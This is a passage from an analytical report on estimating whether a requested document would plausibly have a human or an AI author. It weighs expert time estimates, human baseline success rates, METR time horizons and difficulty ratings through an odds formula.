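Assuming the wrong worker causes far more error here than a larger spread does. If the expert has a maintainer in mind but the prompt implies an outsider, the task will almost certainly exceed the limit, even at the low end of METR's range of 5 to 18. A larger spread lowers the chance of exceeding the limit in that row only because the typical outsider already needs well over eight hours, so more variation puts more people under it.

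To keep the chance at or below 5%, a user needs *z* to be at least 1.64. With an eight-hour limit and no bias, that means accepting only estimates below about 2.6 hours if the spread is a factor of 2, or below about 1.3 hours if it is a factor of 3. This margin excludes every subtask with an estimate between three and eight hours, although people could finish most of them in time.

### From time to authorship

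Even a perfect time estimate would not determine authorship, because the odds formula requires the fraction of human work that reaches the requested standard. Time estimates like SWE-bench's describe only the people who succeed, without giving the fraction who do.

Some long tasks are routine. To learn how the developers in their trial spent their time, Becker and colleagues had people label 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, at a resolution of about ten seconds. This takes weeks but requires only patience and a working knowledge of programming. An eight-hour limit would reject a request for those labels, even though a person could plausibly have produced them. If the predictor would have attributed them to a person, the rejection is a false alarm.

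The opposite error is more dangerous. A proof may take ten minutes to write down once someone has the idea, even though almost nobody would think of it. Suppose an expert estimates 30 minutes for each of two proofs, thinking of a person who already sees how to do them. AI makes 1% of the attempts at each proof, and half of its attempts succeed. If half of the human attempts at the first proof also succeed, the probability that AI wrote a successful proof is 1%. If only 1 in 10,000 human attempts at the second succeeds, that probability is 98%. Both estimates are well under an eight-hour limit, so the second proof would wrongly count as within human reach.

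In principle, the expert could include the time needed to find the idea. But an expert who doesn't know the proof has little basis for judging how long the search would take, and one who does know it may find the idea obvious. Most people might never find it, and an average duration can't represent that.

Human time is also an unreliable predictor of the other half of the formula, the fraction of AI work that reaches the standard. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks are hardly more difficult for AI when they take people 30 minutes than when they take 2.

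More time also does not guarantee better work, as the contractor's 113 minutes showed. An estimate is meaningful only for a stated standard of quality. A researcher might write a passable survey of a field in a week but need a year for one that specialists would cite, so the expert should estimate the time for the version that the prompt describes.

Time estimates are most informative when the prompt limits the time available. A prompt might date a detailed proof two days after the question first appeared. If experts would need three months to produce that proof, a human author is implausible, however ordinary the steps are. The comparison must use calendar time, but most estimates count hours of labour. Becker and colleagues, for instance, told their developers to record only active work, not days spent waiting for a review. A hundred hours of labour could take three people a week, or one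 person several months of evenings.

The same reasoning applies to Hubinger and colleagues' "max human" limit of about five years' work by an ideal group. An estimate that such a group would need 50 years would be a strong reason to reject a request, but an estimate of 30 minutes is a much weaker reason to accept one, because it may hold only for the rare person who can do the task at all.

It might be better to ask the expert how many out of 100 qualified people would reach the standard within eight hours. The answer would be closer to the fraction used in the formula, and it would distinguish between the two proofs. It would still be a guess, and the records of forecasts and actual hours don't show how accurate experts would be at making it.

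## Success rates of people who attempt the task

A human baseline measures the share of human attempts that meet the standard, instead of relying on an expert's guess. If the people tested resemble the author described in the prompt, this share directly estimates the human fraction in the odds formula. It also reflects how hard it is to find an idea, which a time estimate can easily miss.

### Designing a baseline

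*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of test tasks on biology skills that matter for biosecurity, has a fairly typical design. Its developers recruited biologists with a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, and checked their CVs for at least one year of laboratory work and two years of programming in Python. The biologists had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished. They were not allowed to use AI, which would have made the human baseline partly a measure of the AI's ability. The developers enforced this rule by using screenshots of the biologists' screens and comparing their submissions with answers from AI models.

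The time limit can matter as much as the choice of people. For *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of finding obscure facts on the Korean web, four native speakers made one attempt at each question, with a 30-minute limit. They answered 1 of 30 questions correctly on the hand-checked part of the test. According to the paper, this result doesn't measure what people could do with unlimited time, collaborators or specialised tools.

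Human success rates also depend on how the work is scored. In *PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad physics problems, human contestants got 48.5% of the final answers right but scored 65.2 for the steps of their reasoning. The final-answer rate is the relevant figure for a user who needs a correct answer, though the reasoning score may matter more to someone who only wants a sensible approach.

The conditions under which people attempted the task should match the working conditions the prompt implies for its author. If the prompt looks like a journal article, its author had months, a library and colleagues to ask, so a 45-minute closed-book test would make the work look too hard for people.

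### METR's baselines

METR's largest set of baselines comes from HCAST, a collection of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of its tasks, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, baseliners generally got the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and a program scored the results. Baseliners earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others.

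People succeeded in 286 of about 460 attempts, or 62%. The other 174 or so were probably not all failures, because METR also threw out attempts with problems such as the use of a banned AI tool. On a separate set of tasks that take only seconds, METR's own staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%. That rate is high partly because METR had dropped every task that more than one person failed.

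On the longest tasks, the success rate was often below 50%. Kwa and colleagues also calculated the baseliners' 50% time horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time. It was about 1.5 hours, although one would expect around eight because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task.

METR considers this success rate artificially low. Some baseliners lacked the expertise for a particular task. Others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The pay scheme also gave baseliners an incentive to guess quickly or abandon a hard task, since they could expect to earn more on the next one.

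In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 486 members of the public tried to work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Successful attempts lasted a median of 8.1 minutes and unsuccessful ones 5.9, which suggests that many of those who failed gave up well before they ran out of time. Psychologists distinguish performance (what someone does in a test) from competence (what they are able to do). *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* points out that the way a test is run can make the two differ.

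METR's objection is convincing if the aim is to measure what people can do. It is weaker for author inference, because people outside the laboratory also get bored or leave for better-paid work, and someone who abandons a proof leaves none for a predictor to attribute to them. How far the objection applies depends on whether the supposed author would have had more reason to persist than a contractor with another paid task waiting, as the maintainer of a program probably would.

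### The bias from counting only successes

METR estimates how long a task takes by averaging the times of only the people who succeeded. Suppose six people would need 2, 3, 5, 12, 20 and 40 hours for a task, but each stops after eight hours. Only the first three finish, and their geometric mean is 3.1 hours, which is less than half the geometric mean of 8.1 hours for all six.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be largest for long tasks, where failures are most common. They accepted it because measuring how the chance of success rises with time would take far more attempts per task than they could collect, and because many failures seemed to have little to do with the task itself.

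Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, can partly correct estimates of task length for failed attempts. It treats a failed attempt of five hours as evidence that the task takes that person more than five hours. METR says this would increase its measured task lengths. But the standard version assumes that people who stop would otherwise have done about as well as those who carry on. If someone stops because the task is beyond them, that assumption is false, and the corrected length will still be too short.

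The longest tasks often have no measured human times to correct. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its expanded suite that take eight hours or more. A user who compares task lengths like these with a time limit is therefore likely to judge some subtasks to be within human reach when most people would fail them.

### Measuring quality in a fixed time

Experts who attempted RE-Bench, a set of seven research problems in machine learning, had eight hours to get the best score they could. The more usual method is to time people until they reach a target. One problem is to make a training program run faster without changing its behaviour. The experts could use AI tools, so their scores may be somewhat too high.

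The result is a distribution of quality, from which a user can work out a success rate for any standard. Suppose ten experts try to speed up a program, and two make it more than four times as fast. A request for a fourfold speed-up then has a success rate of 20%. If that is too low, the user can check how many experts doubled the speed and ask for a twofold speed-up instead, without needing new attempts.

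METR counts an attempt as a success if its score reaches the experts' average. About half of the experts should succeed if the scores are roughly symmetric. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which compiles results from METR's public logs, gives a 97% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. That model therefore succeeds about twice as often as the experts. By the odds formula, an AI of this ability is more likely than a human expert to be the author of a successful attempt if it makes more than about a third of all attempts.

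### Experts and undergraduates on hard mathematics

The research group Epoch AI ran a competition to set a human baseline for FrontierMath, a collection of problems that range from advanced undergraduate level to ones that challenge Fields medallists. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that about forty people worked in eight teams for 4.5 hours on 23 problems. They could use the internet, but not generative AI or outside help. Most teams were an even mix of exceptional undergraduates and experts with graduate training in a relevant field, and Epoch AI did not score the two groups separately.

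The average team solved 19% of the 23 problems, and eight problems (35%) were solved by at least one team. The set included eight problems that needed no more than an undergraduate's background knowledge. The average team solved about half of these, and six (75%) were solved by at least one team. Of the other 15, which needed more background knowledge, only two were solved by any team.

Even those two may understate what specialists can do. The harder problems covered four fields, and no team had an expert in all four. Teams also had only 4.5 hours for 23 problems, or less than 12 minutes per problem, although members could split up the work. Participants who answered a survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. A low score in this competition is decent evidence that a mixed group would fail in an afternoon, but little evidence about whether a specialist would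 fail given a month.

### What reviews of human baselines have found

Often there is no published human baseline that users might borrow to save money. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed papers that introduce tests for language models and found a human baseline in 146 of them and none in 305.

Published baselines also have serious weaknesses. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined two well-known sets of language tests, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. In one SuperGLUE task, people answered only 100 questions, or 3% of those given to the AI systems. Where the developers disclosed pay, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. On a task for which they did not disclose it, people got 18% of simple true-or-false judgements wrong. Declerck and colleagues also found errors in the answer keys and missing details about who the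 participants were.

Some of the human scores were averages over individuals, while others came from a majority vote, which can be much more accurate than the individual voters. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered 600 questions with an average accuracy of 73.3%, but at least five of the eight chose the right answer on 94% of the questions. A user who took 94% as a single chemist's success rate would greatly overestimate it.

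Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, found that studies often left out how many people took part, how they were recruited, or how much their scores varied. One claim that a program had outperformed humans relied on a single person. They recommend running a small pilot to check that people understand the task, giving people and machines the same test items, including easy questions to identify people who aren't paying attention, and excluding members of the research team. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, AI developers should report how many people provided the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had.

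### What a handful of attempts can show

Suppose four people attempt a subtask and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of four failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴. This equals 5% when *p* is 53%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be anything up to 53%. The same calculation gives the limits for larger samples:

| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest true success rate at 95% confidence |
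| --- | --- |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even large studies have few attempts at any single task, which puts them near the top of this table. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 members of the public on visual puzzles, paying them $115–150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 per correct task. Only two to ten people attempted each puzzle in the final set. *ARC-AGI-3* averaged about seven attempts per puzzle.

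A small sample of human attempts can more easily show that a subtask is easy than that it is hard. Suppose AI makes 10% of the attempts at a subtask and succeeds in half of them. By the odds formula, a successful answer is more likely to come from a human than from AI if people succeed in more than about 5.6% of their attempts. Two successes in four human attempts are enough to show this, because they put the true rate above 9.8% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5.6% with the same confidence would take 53 failures in a row.

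A cautious user could reject every subtask that doesn't get at least two successes in four attempts. But if people's true success rate is 20%, which is well above what the formula requires, this rule rejects the subtask 82% of the time. With a baseline this small, the rule would therefore reject many subtasks that are within human reach.

The 10% in this example is a share of attempts. AI-text detectors measure shares of published text, and most failed attempts are never published, so a user can't put the detectors' figures directly into this calculation.

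The calculation also assumes that the baseliners are a random sample of the people who might have written the text. With few baseliners, the result can depend on what one of them knows. *ARCANA* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, had six participants. One of its puzzles relied on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, and the one participant who knew the law solved it. If someone else had taken that participant's place, the success rate might have been zero, and among physicists it would probably have been much higher.

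### When a rare success is certain to exist

The opposite error is to treat one human success as proof that a request is safe. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 can prove a certain lemma, and 10,000 people try. On average ten will succeed, and the chance that at least one does is 99.995%. A literature search would then find a human proof, even though a baseline with ten people would record no success 99% of the time.

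People can prove the lemma, but a given proof of it isn't necessarily likely to be by a person, since AI may have written many more proofs of it than people have. The ten people who have proved it are also very different from a typical person who tries. If all ten specialize in the same narrow field, and the prompt convincingly presents its author as a specialist in that field, then the success rate of mathematicians in general is the wrong baseline.

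Chollet and colleagues kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least part of it. That was a sensible way to meet their aim of showing that a puzzle is solvable. It would be a weak test for clearing requests, because two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

### Estimating the best person or team

Sometimes the user needs to know what the best people could do. For example, Hubinger and colleagues' "max human" limit depends on what an ideal group could accomplish. The best result in a small sample is a poor guide to the limits of human ability. The best of eight people chosen at random will on average outperform about 89% of the population, and the chance that the group includes anyone from the top 1% is 8%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 people.

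Large samples are easier to get from competitions. *MathArena* (2025) compares AI models with human entrants in recent mathematics contests, which have enough entrants to identify the top 1%. But contests only cover problems that organisers can set and mark, and they attract people who practise for them.

Statisticians can also extrapolate beyond the best result so far. *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (Einmahl and He, 2025) does this for sprinting. They collected 25,244 times by 5,618 male athletes and examined roughly the fastest 5%. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima and minima, predicts how speeds bunch together near a limit. With a suitable transformation of the rankings, the top speeds fall nearly on a straight line, and extending the line to rank zero gives the limit. Usain Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds. Einmahl and He estimate that the fastest possible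 time for men under current conditions is 9.56 seconds, with a 95% bound of 9.49.

For women, with less than half as much data, the bound is 0.29 seconds below the record, and Einmahl and He attribute part of this wider margin to the smaller sample. In a baseline of eight people, the fastest 5% is less than one person. *How much can a human being lift?* (2026) describes a second approach, which models the whole population of performances rather than just the best ones. This uses more of the data, but the estimate of the limit then depends on the model being accurate at the extremes. Both approaches also need a continuous score, like RE-Bench's, because a record of passes and failures doesn't show how far anyone was from the limit.

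Success rates are harder to estimate for teams than for individuals. Epoch AI considers 35%, the share of problems that at least one team solved, too generous a measure of human ability because it gives people eight chances at each problem. The figure also assumes that somebody can tell which of the eight answers is correct. Epoch AI's best guess for the competition is 20–30%. Combining separate answers can also underestimate a group, since people who work together may solve a problem that none of them could solve alone. A contest of a few hours also can't show what such a group would achieve in five years.

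### The subtask has to exist first

Before anyone can attempt a subtask, someone has to write it down in full and decide how to score it. The scoring is often wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts check the questions in several physics tests, and they found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in one set written by specialists. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, reports that Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of the original FrontierMath problems, so some of the teams' correct answers may have been counted as wrong. Many useful subtasks, such as proposing a promising experiment, have no answer key. Human judges can score these, but they may disagree about what counts as success.

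If one of four baseliners proves a lemma, the user has the proof and no longer needs to ask the predictor for it. Baselines are therefore useful mainly when the user runs them on a sample of similar subtasks and applies the success rate to the rest. But a 50% success rate for a group of lemmas could mean that people prove each one half the time, or that everybody proves half of them and nobody proves the others. In the second case, half of the requests the user clears would be for proofs that no baseliner could produce.

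The sampled tasks may also be easier than the subtasks they represent. METR confirmed that each task in its original suite was possible by having someone complete it at least once, and this check can't be done for a problem that is still unsolved.

Splitting a problem into subtasks also makes human success rates harder to measure, because later subtasks often depend on earlier answers. If the second lemma builds on what the model writes for the first, people can't attempt it until the model has answered, and a chain of 20 such steps would need 20 rounds of recruitment.

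## What AI time horizons add

The odds formula requires both the human success rate and the fraction of AI work that reaches the standard. A time horizon gives a rough estimate of the second. METR has published horizons for many leading models, so a user can look one up without running any tests.

### The formula

METR has an AI system attempt each task in its suite several times and records which attempts succeed. It then fits a curve that relates the success rate to how long the task takes people:

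probability of success = logistic(slope × (log horizon − log human time))

Here logistic(*x*) means 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*x*), which turns any number into a probability. If the human time equals the horizon, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. With logarithms to base 2, the bracket is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon. On this scale, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6.

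Suppose an AI has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings below the horizon, so the AI's probability of success is logistic(0.6 × 2), or 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the probability is logistic(−0.6 × 2), or 23%. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. This AI's 80% horizon is about 48 minutes.

A time horizon is measured in the hours a task takes people. According to METR, AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A task also has to be one connected piece of work, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, labelling 143 hours of screen recordings is a very short task repeated many times, and an AI with a short horizon might manage it. The relevant length is therefore that of the longest part that can't be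 split up.

### A long horizon is a warning

Time horizons measure what an AI can do, but they are easy to misread as a measure of what people can do because they are given in human hours. An AI with a 12-hour horizon would probably succeed at a six-hour subtask, which makes an AI author more plausible. The horizon doesn't measure how many people would succeed, so it isn't evidence that the subtask is within human reach.

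Each horizon belongs to a particular AI with a release date, so a user can estimate what AI could have done when the document in the prompt was supposedly written. The table does this for a software task that takes people two hours. It assumes that the slope is 0.6, AI makes 10% of the attempts, and half of the human attempts succeed. The horizon for GPT-4 is from Nguyen and Fithian, and those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are from METR. For GPT-6 Astra, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a horizon of about a working week, which the table treats as 40 hours.

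| AI system | Date | 50% horizon | AI success on a two-hour task | Probability of an AI author |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 53% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 83% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 40 hours | 93% | 17% |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the probability that the author is an AI rises about tenfold. After that, the horizon grows more than seventeenfold, but the probability only rises from 11% to 17%. AI can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so its advantage over people can't exceed 1 divided by the human success rate. If people succeed half the time, for example, AI can have at most a twofold advantage.

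That maximum is much higher for tasks that people usually fail. If only 1 in 100 human attempts succeeded, the probability of an AI author would be 36% in the first row and 91% in the last. Once AI can do a task fairly reliably, the human success rate affects this probability far more than any further growth in the horizon.

A horizon much shorter than the task is more reassuring because it means few AI attempts reach the standard, but it doesn't show that people can do the task. If AI proves a lemma in 1% of attempts and people prove it in 0.01%, a successful proof is still more likely to come from AI unless people make at least 100 times as many attempts.

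### Where the human and AI curves cross

The 50% success rate METR uses to define time horizons is arbitrary, and people don't reach it on every task either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post from early 2026, proposes comparing AI with people at each task length. It finds the task length at which METR's fitted curves for AI systems and human baseliners cross.

The human curve has a slope of 0.38, so human success falls more slowly with task length than GPT-5's. The curves cross at about 4.5 hours, where people and GPT-5 both succeed around 36% of the time. GPT-5 does better than people on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

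At the task length where the success curves cross, the probability that the author is an AI equals AI's share of the attempts. On these curves, AI does better than people on shorter tasks, which is a drawback of a rule that accepts only short subtasks. The advantage is small, though. On a 15-minute task, the curves give GPT-5 a success rate of about 86% and people about 74%.

Small changes in the curves move the crossing enormously. For Claude Opus 4.5, the post calculates a crossing at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The model's slope is 0.40, so its curve is almost parallel to the human one, and calculating the crossing means dividing by the tiny difference between the slopes. The post warns against taking the figure seriously.

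The post also tries a stronger human baseline, because METR doubts its baseliners had enough reason to persist. On the measured curve, people succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks. If they succeeded at 50% instead, the crossing for Opus 4.5 would fall from 444 billion minutes to 35.9.

The odds formula, however, depends on the ratio of the two success rates at the subtask's length, which is far more stable than the crossing. On its fitted curve, Opus 4.5 succeeds at about 33% of 16-hour tasks, which is 1.5 times the measured human rate and about 0.67 times the rate for the stronger human baseline. Choosing the stronger baseline therefore lowers the odds of an AI author by a factor of about 2.3, even though it moves the crossing from hundreds of thousands of years to about half an hour.

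### Does human time predict AI success?

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 26 AIs. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each task's difficulty for AI based on which systems succeeded at it. They then fitted a flexible curve relating this difficulty to the time people take, whereas METR's formula assumes a straight line.

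Difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller improvement in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A curve with this flat stretch also predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting better than a straight line did. Using the curve mainly changes the estimated horizons of models in the 2–15 minute range, such as GPT-4, and makes little difference to those of the strongest models.

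Cutting a subtask from 25 minutes to 5 barely changes its difficulty for AI. The cut still helps if it makes people much more likely to succeed.

Human time can predict AI success well on average but badly for a single task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the AIs, Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% they would have expected if the attempts had been independent.

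A 50% success rate therefore mostly describes a group of tasks. Suppose AI makes 10% of the attempts at a subtask and people make the rest, succeeding 5% of the time. If AI succeeds 50% of the time, the probability that AI wrote a successful answer is 53%. That probability rises to 69% if AI always succeeds at the subtask and falls to zero if it always fails. The obvious way to find out how well AI does on the subtask is to have an existing AI try it, but if it succeeds, the user may no longer need the predictor.

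### Office work and other written tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of work than METR and found that human time predicts AI success only weakly. They took more than 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations, wrote specific examples of them, and had 41 language models answer. People with experience of the work then gave the answers over 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

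The models reached that standard 60% of the time. From there, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes people lowers the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data and found a slope four times as steep, so the same increase would lower the success rate from 60% to about 34%. Success would fall from 60% to 50% if METR's tasks took about 2.4 times as long, or if the occupational tasks took about 32 times as long.

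In METR's tasks, AI systems use tools over many steps and a program checks the result, so one uncorrected mistake can make the whole attempt fail. Mertens and colleagues instead put all the necessary information in the prompt and asked for no more than 700 words. Workers judged the answers and reported how long the tasks would take, whereas METR times people where it can. Mertens and colleagues also kept only tasks on which GPT-4 predicted that a language model would save at least 10% of the time, which excludes the work AI was least suited to.

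Mertens and colleagues checked other explanations for the flat curve. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changed its slope. Errors in the reported times would flatten the curve, but the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap, and they consider that implausible. They think the more important reason may be that METR's tasks have more definite right answers. The scoring could also contribute, because someone reading a short answer may miss mistakes that a program would catch, and long tasks probably offer more chances for such mistakes.

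The relationship between task length and AI success also varied by occupation. In half of the 22 job families, longer tasks were clearly harder for AI, and a tenfold increase in length lowered a 60% success rate by 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues found no clear relationship in the other half, which included legal work.

For this kind of work, the length of a subtask is a poor guide to whether AI could have written it. METR considers a time horizon meaningless for a set of tasks if most models have a slope below 0.25 per doubling of task length, and the slope for the occupational tasks is about 0.08.

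The success rates are more useful here than a horizon. The best models of mid-2024 succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take people 1.5 hours, and those of late 2025 at over 70%. A further rise to 100% could raise the odds of an AI author by a factor of about 1.4 at most. The required standard matters more, since 60% of answers across all the models were at least minimally sufficient but only 27% were better than an average worker's. A user who asks for outstanding work therefore can't use a success rate measured for acceptable work.

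### Horizons in other fields

Even where a horizon is meaningful, it can differ greatly from the one for software. In its 2025 comparison of fields, METR found that horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a website by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. An AI with a two-hour horizon for software would therefore have a horizon of about one to three minutes for visual computer use. For questions about videos, METR found little relationship between the time humans needed and AI success.

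AI models are also weaker at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests from METR's latest work. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR has also found that AI models score substantially lower when people assess the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

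Many subtasks a user might want from a predictor, such as choosing a promising experiment, depend on this kind of judgement. AI probably does them well less often than the software horizon suggests, which makes an AI author less likely, provided the prompt establishes that the work is good. If the prompt asks for a proposal but gives no evidence that it is a good one, an AI could easily have written it.

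### The latest measurements and their errors

METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer tasks, and METR estimated how long these would take humans. In a news report on METR's work for The Information, Faisal reports a time horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra and says that the horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months.

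METR needed longer tasks because the old suite had become nearly too easy for the best models. None of the tasks in that suite took people more than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. If an AI succeeds at almost every task in a suite, it is hard to tell from the results whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

Time-horizon estimates were already very uncertain below 16 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally.

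Reasonable changes to the analysis also move the estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that leaving out publicly available tasks lowers the time horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Replacing all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes lowers it to 9 hours, even though the model's results improve, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

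Human times add further error. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

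Analysts disagree about whether the published 80% horizons are too short or too long. METR's alternative curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%, but Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and Moss argues that the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it.

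These errors matter less for inferring the author than for forecasting AI progress. With a slope of 0.6, Opus 4.6 would succeed at 41% of eight-hour tasks if its horizon were 5.3 hours, and at 86% if it were 66 hours. A twelvefold difference in the horizon therefore changes the odds of an AI author about twofold.

The range is wider for tasks well beyond the horizon. On a 100-hour task, the same two horizons give success rates of 7% and 41%, nearly a sixfold difference. The slope is also least reliable there. METR points out that the formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. As a result, the predicted success rate on very long tasks depends partly on how often the AI fails at short ones.

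### Putting a horizon into the odds formula

The relevant AI success rate is the one the predictor expects at the date in the prompt. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. A user who dates a request one year ahead, as in Hubinger and colleagues' example of a full solution to alignment, should therefore assume a much longer horizon than today's.

A published horizon also describes one AI system that METR has set up carefully. Much AI text comes from cheaper models or careless use, so the average AI author may succeed less often. But METR doesn't test every public model, and developers may have stronger unreleased ones. People can also run an AI several times and publish only the best result, although this helps less if the attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

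A time horizon doesn't give AI's share of the attempts, which the user has to estimate separately. It provides only one of the formula's inputs, AI's success rate, and a cautious user can often do without it by assuming that AI always succeeds. If AI makes 10% of the attempts, a human author is then more likely as long as people succeed in more than about 11% of theirs. Knowing that the task is right at the AI's horizon lowers that threshold only to about 5.6%, as in the earlier example.

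A horizon makes a bigger difference when it is far shorter than the task. If AI succeeded only 5% of the time, a human success rate of about 0.6% would be enough. With a slope of 0.6, AI success falls to 5% when the task is about 30 times as long as the horizon. For an AI with a 40-hour horizon, that is 1,200 hours of work, or more than half a year for one person. Few software subtasks that a user would consider requesting are that long, though a shorter one would be enough if the prompt convincingly dated it to a time when AI was much weaker.

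## Difficulty ratings by judges, past results and models

The last of the four proxies is a difficulty rating, which can come from judges who read the task, from records of how people did on it, or from AI models. Many exam questions, programming problems and open mathematical problems already have ratings, so a user may find one for a task similar to the subtask without paying anyone to attempt it.

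### Judges who predict the success rate

Exam boards have long asked experts how many people would succeed at a task. Many set pass marks with the Angoff method, in which each judge on a panel imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and predicts the probability that this candidate will answer each question correctly. Teachers can similarly predict what share of a whole class will answer each question correctly. After the test, anyone can compare the predictions with the results.

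Judges are generally better at ranking questions by difficulty than at predicting the percentage of people who will answer each one correctly. Their predictions also tend to be too close to the middle, which makes them too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones.

The odds formula needs a percentage, so a correct ranking isn't enough. Suppose AI makes 10% of the attempts at a subtask and succeeds in half of them. If a judge predicts that 20% of people will succeed, the formula gives a 22% probability that AI wrote a successful answer. If only 5% of people actually succeed, the probability is 53%. Pulling predictions towards the middle therefore makes hard subtasks look safer than they are. A larger panel cancels out errors that differ between judges, but not an error that most of them share.

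School examiners also have an advantage over judges of research subtasks because they have seen thousands of similar candidates answer similar questions, and they get the results every year.

### Ratings computed from results

Test developers can avoid relying on judgement by field testing, which means giving new questions to a large group of real candidates. They then often fit the Rasch model:

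probability of a correct answer = logistic(ability − difficulty)

This is the same S-shaped curve as in METR's formula. A candidate whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. The model estimates abilities and difficulties together, so a question that strong candidates fail gets a higher difficulty rating than one that only weak candidates fail.

Chess ratings use the same curve in different units. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent in games between them. After each game the winner gains points and the loser loses points, with larger changes for more surprising results. Programming contests can treat a problem as an opponent, so solving it counts as a win. The problem's rating is then the rating of a contestant who would solve it half the time.

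Such a rating gives a human success rate only when combined with the ratings of the people who might attempt the problem. Suppose a problem is rated 2,400, and 90% of contestants are rated 1,400, 9% are rated 2,000 and 1% are rated 2,800. Their chances of solving it are 0.3%, 9% and 91%, so about 2% of all contestants succeed, and the top 1% produce almost half of the solutions. If AI rated 3,000 makes a tenth of the attempts, a correct solution has an 84% chance of being the AI's. That chance falls to 11% if the prompt convincingly places the author among the top 1%.

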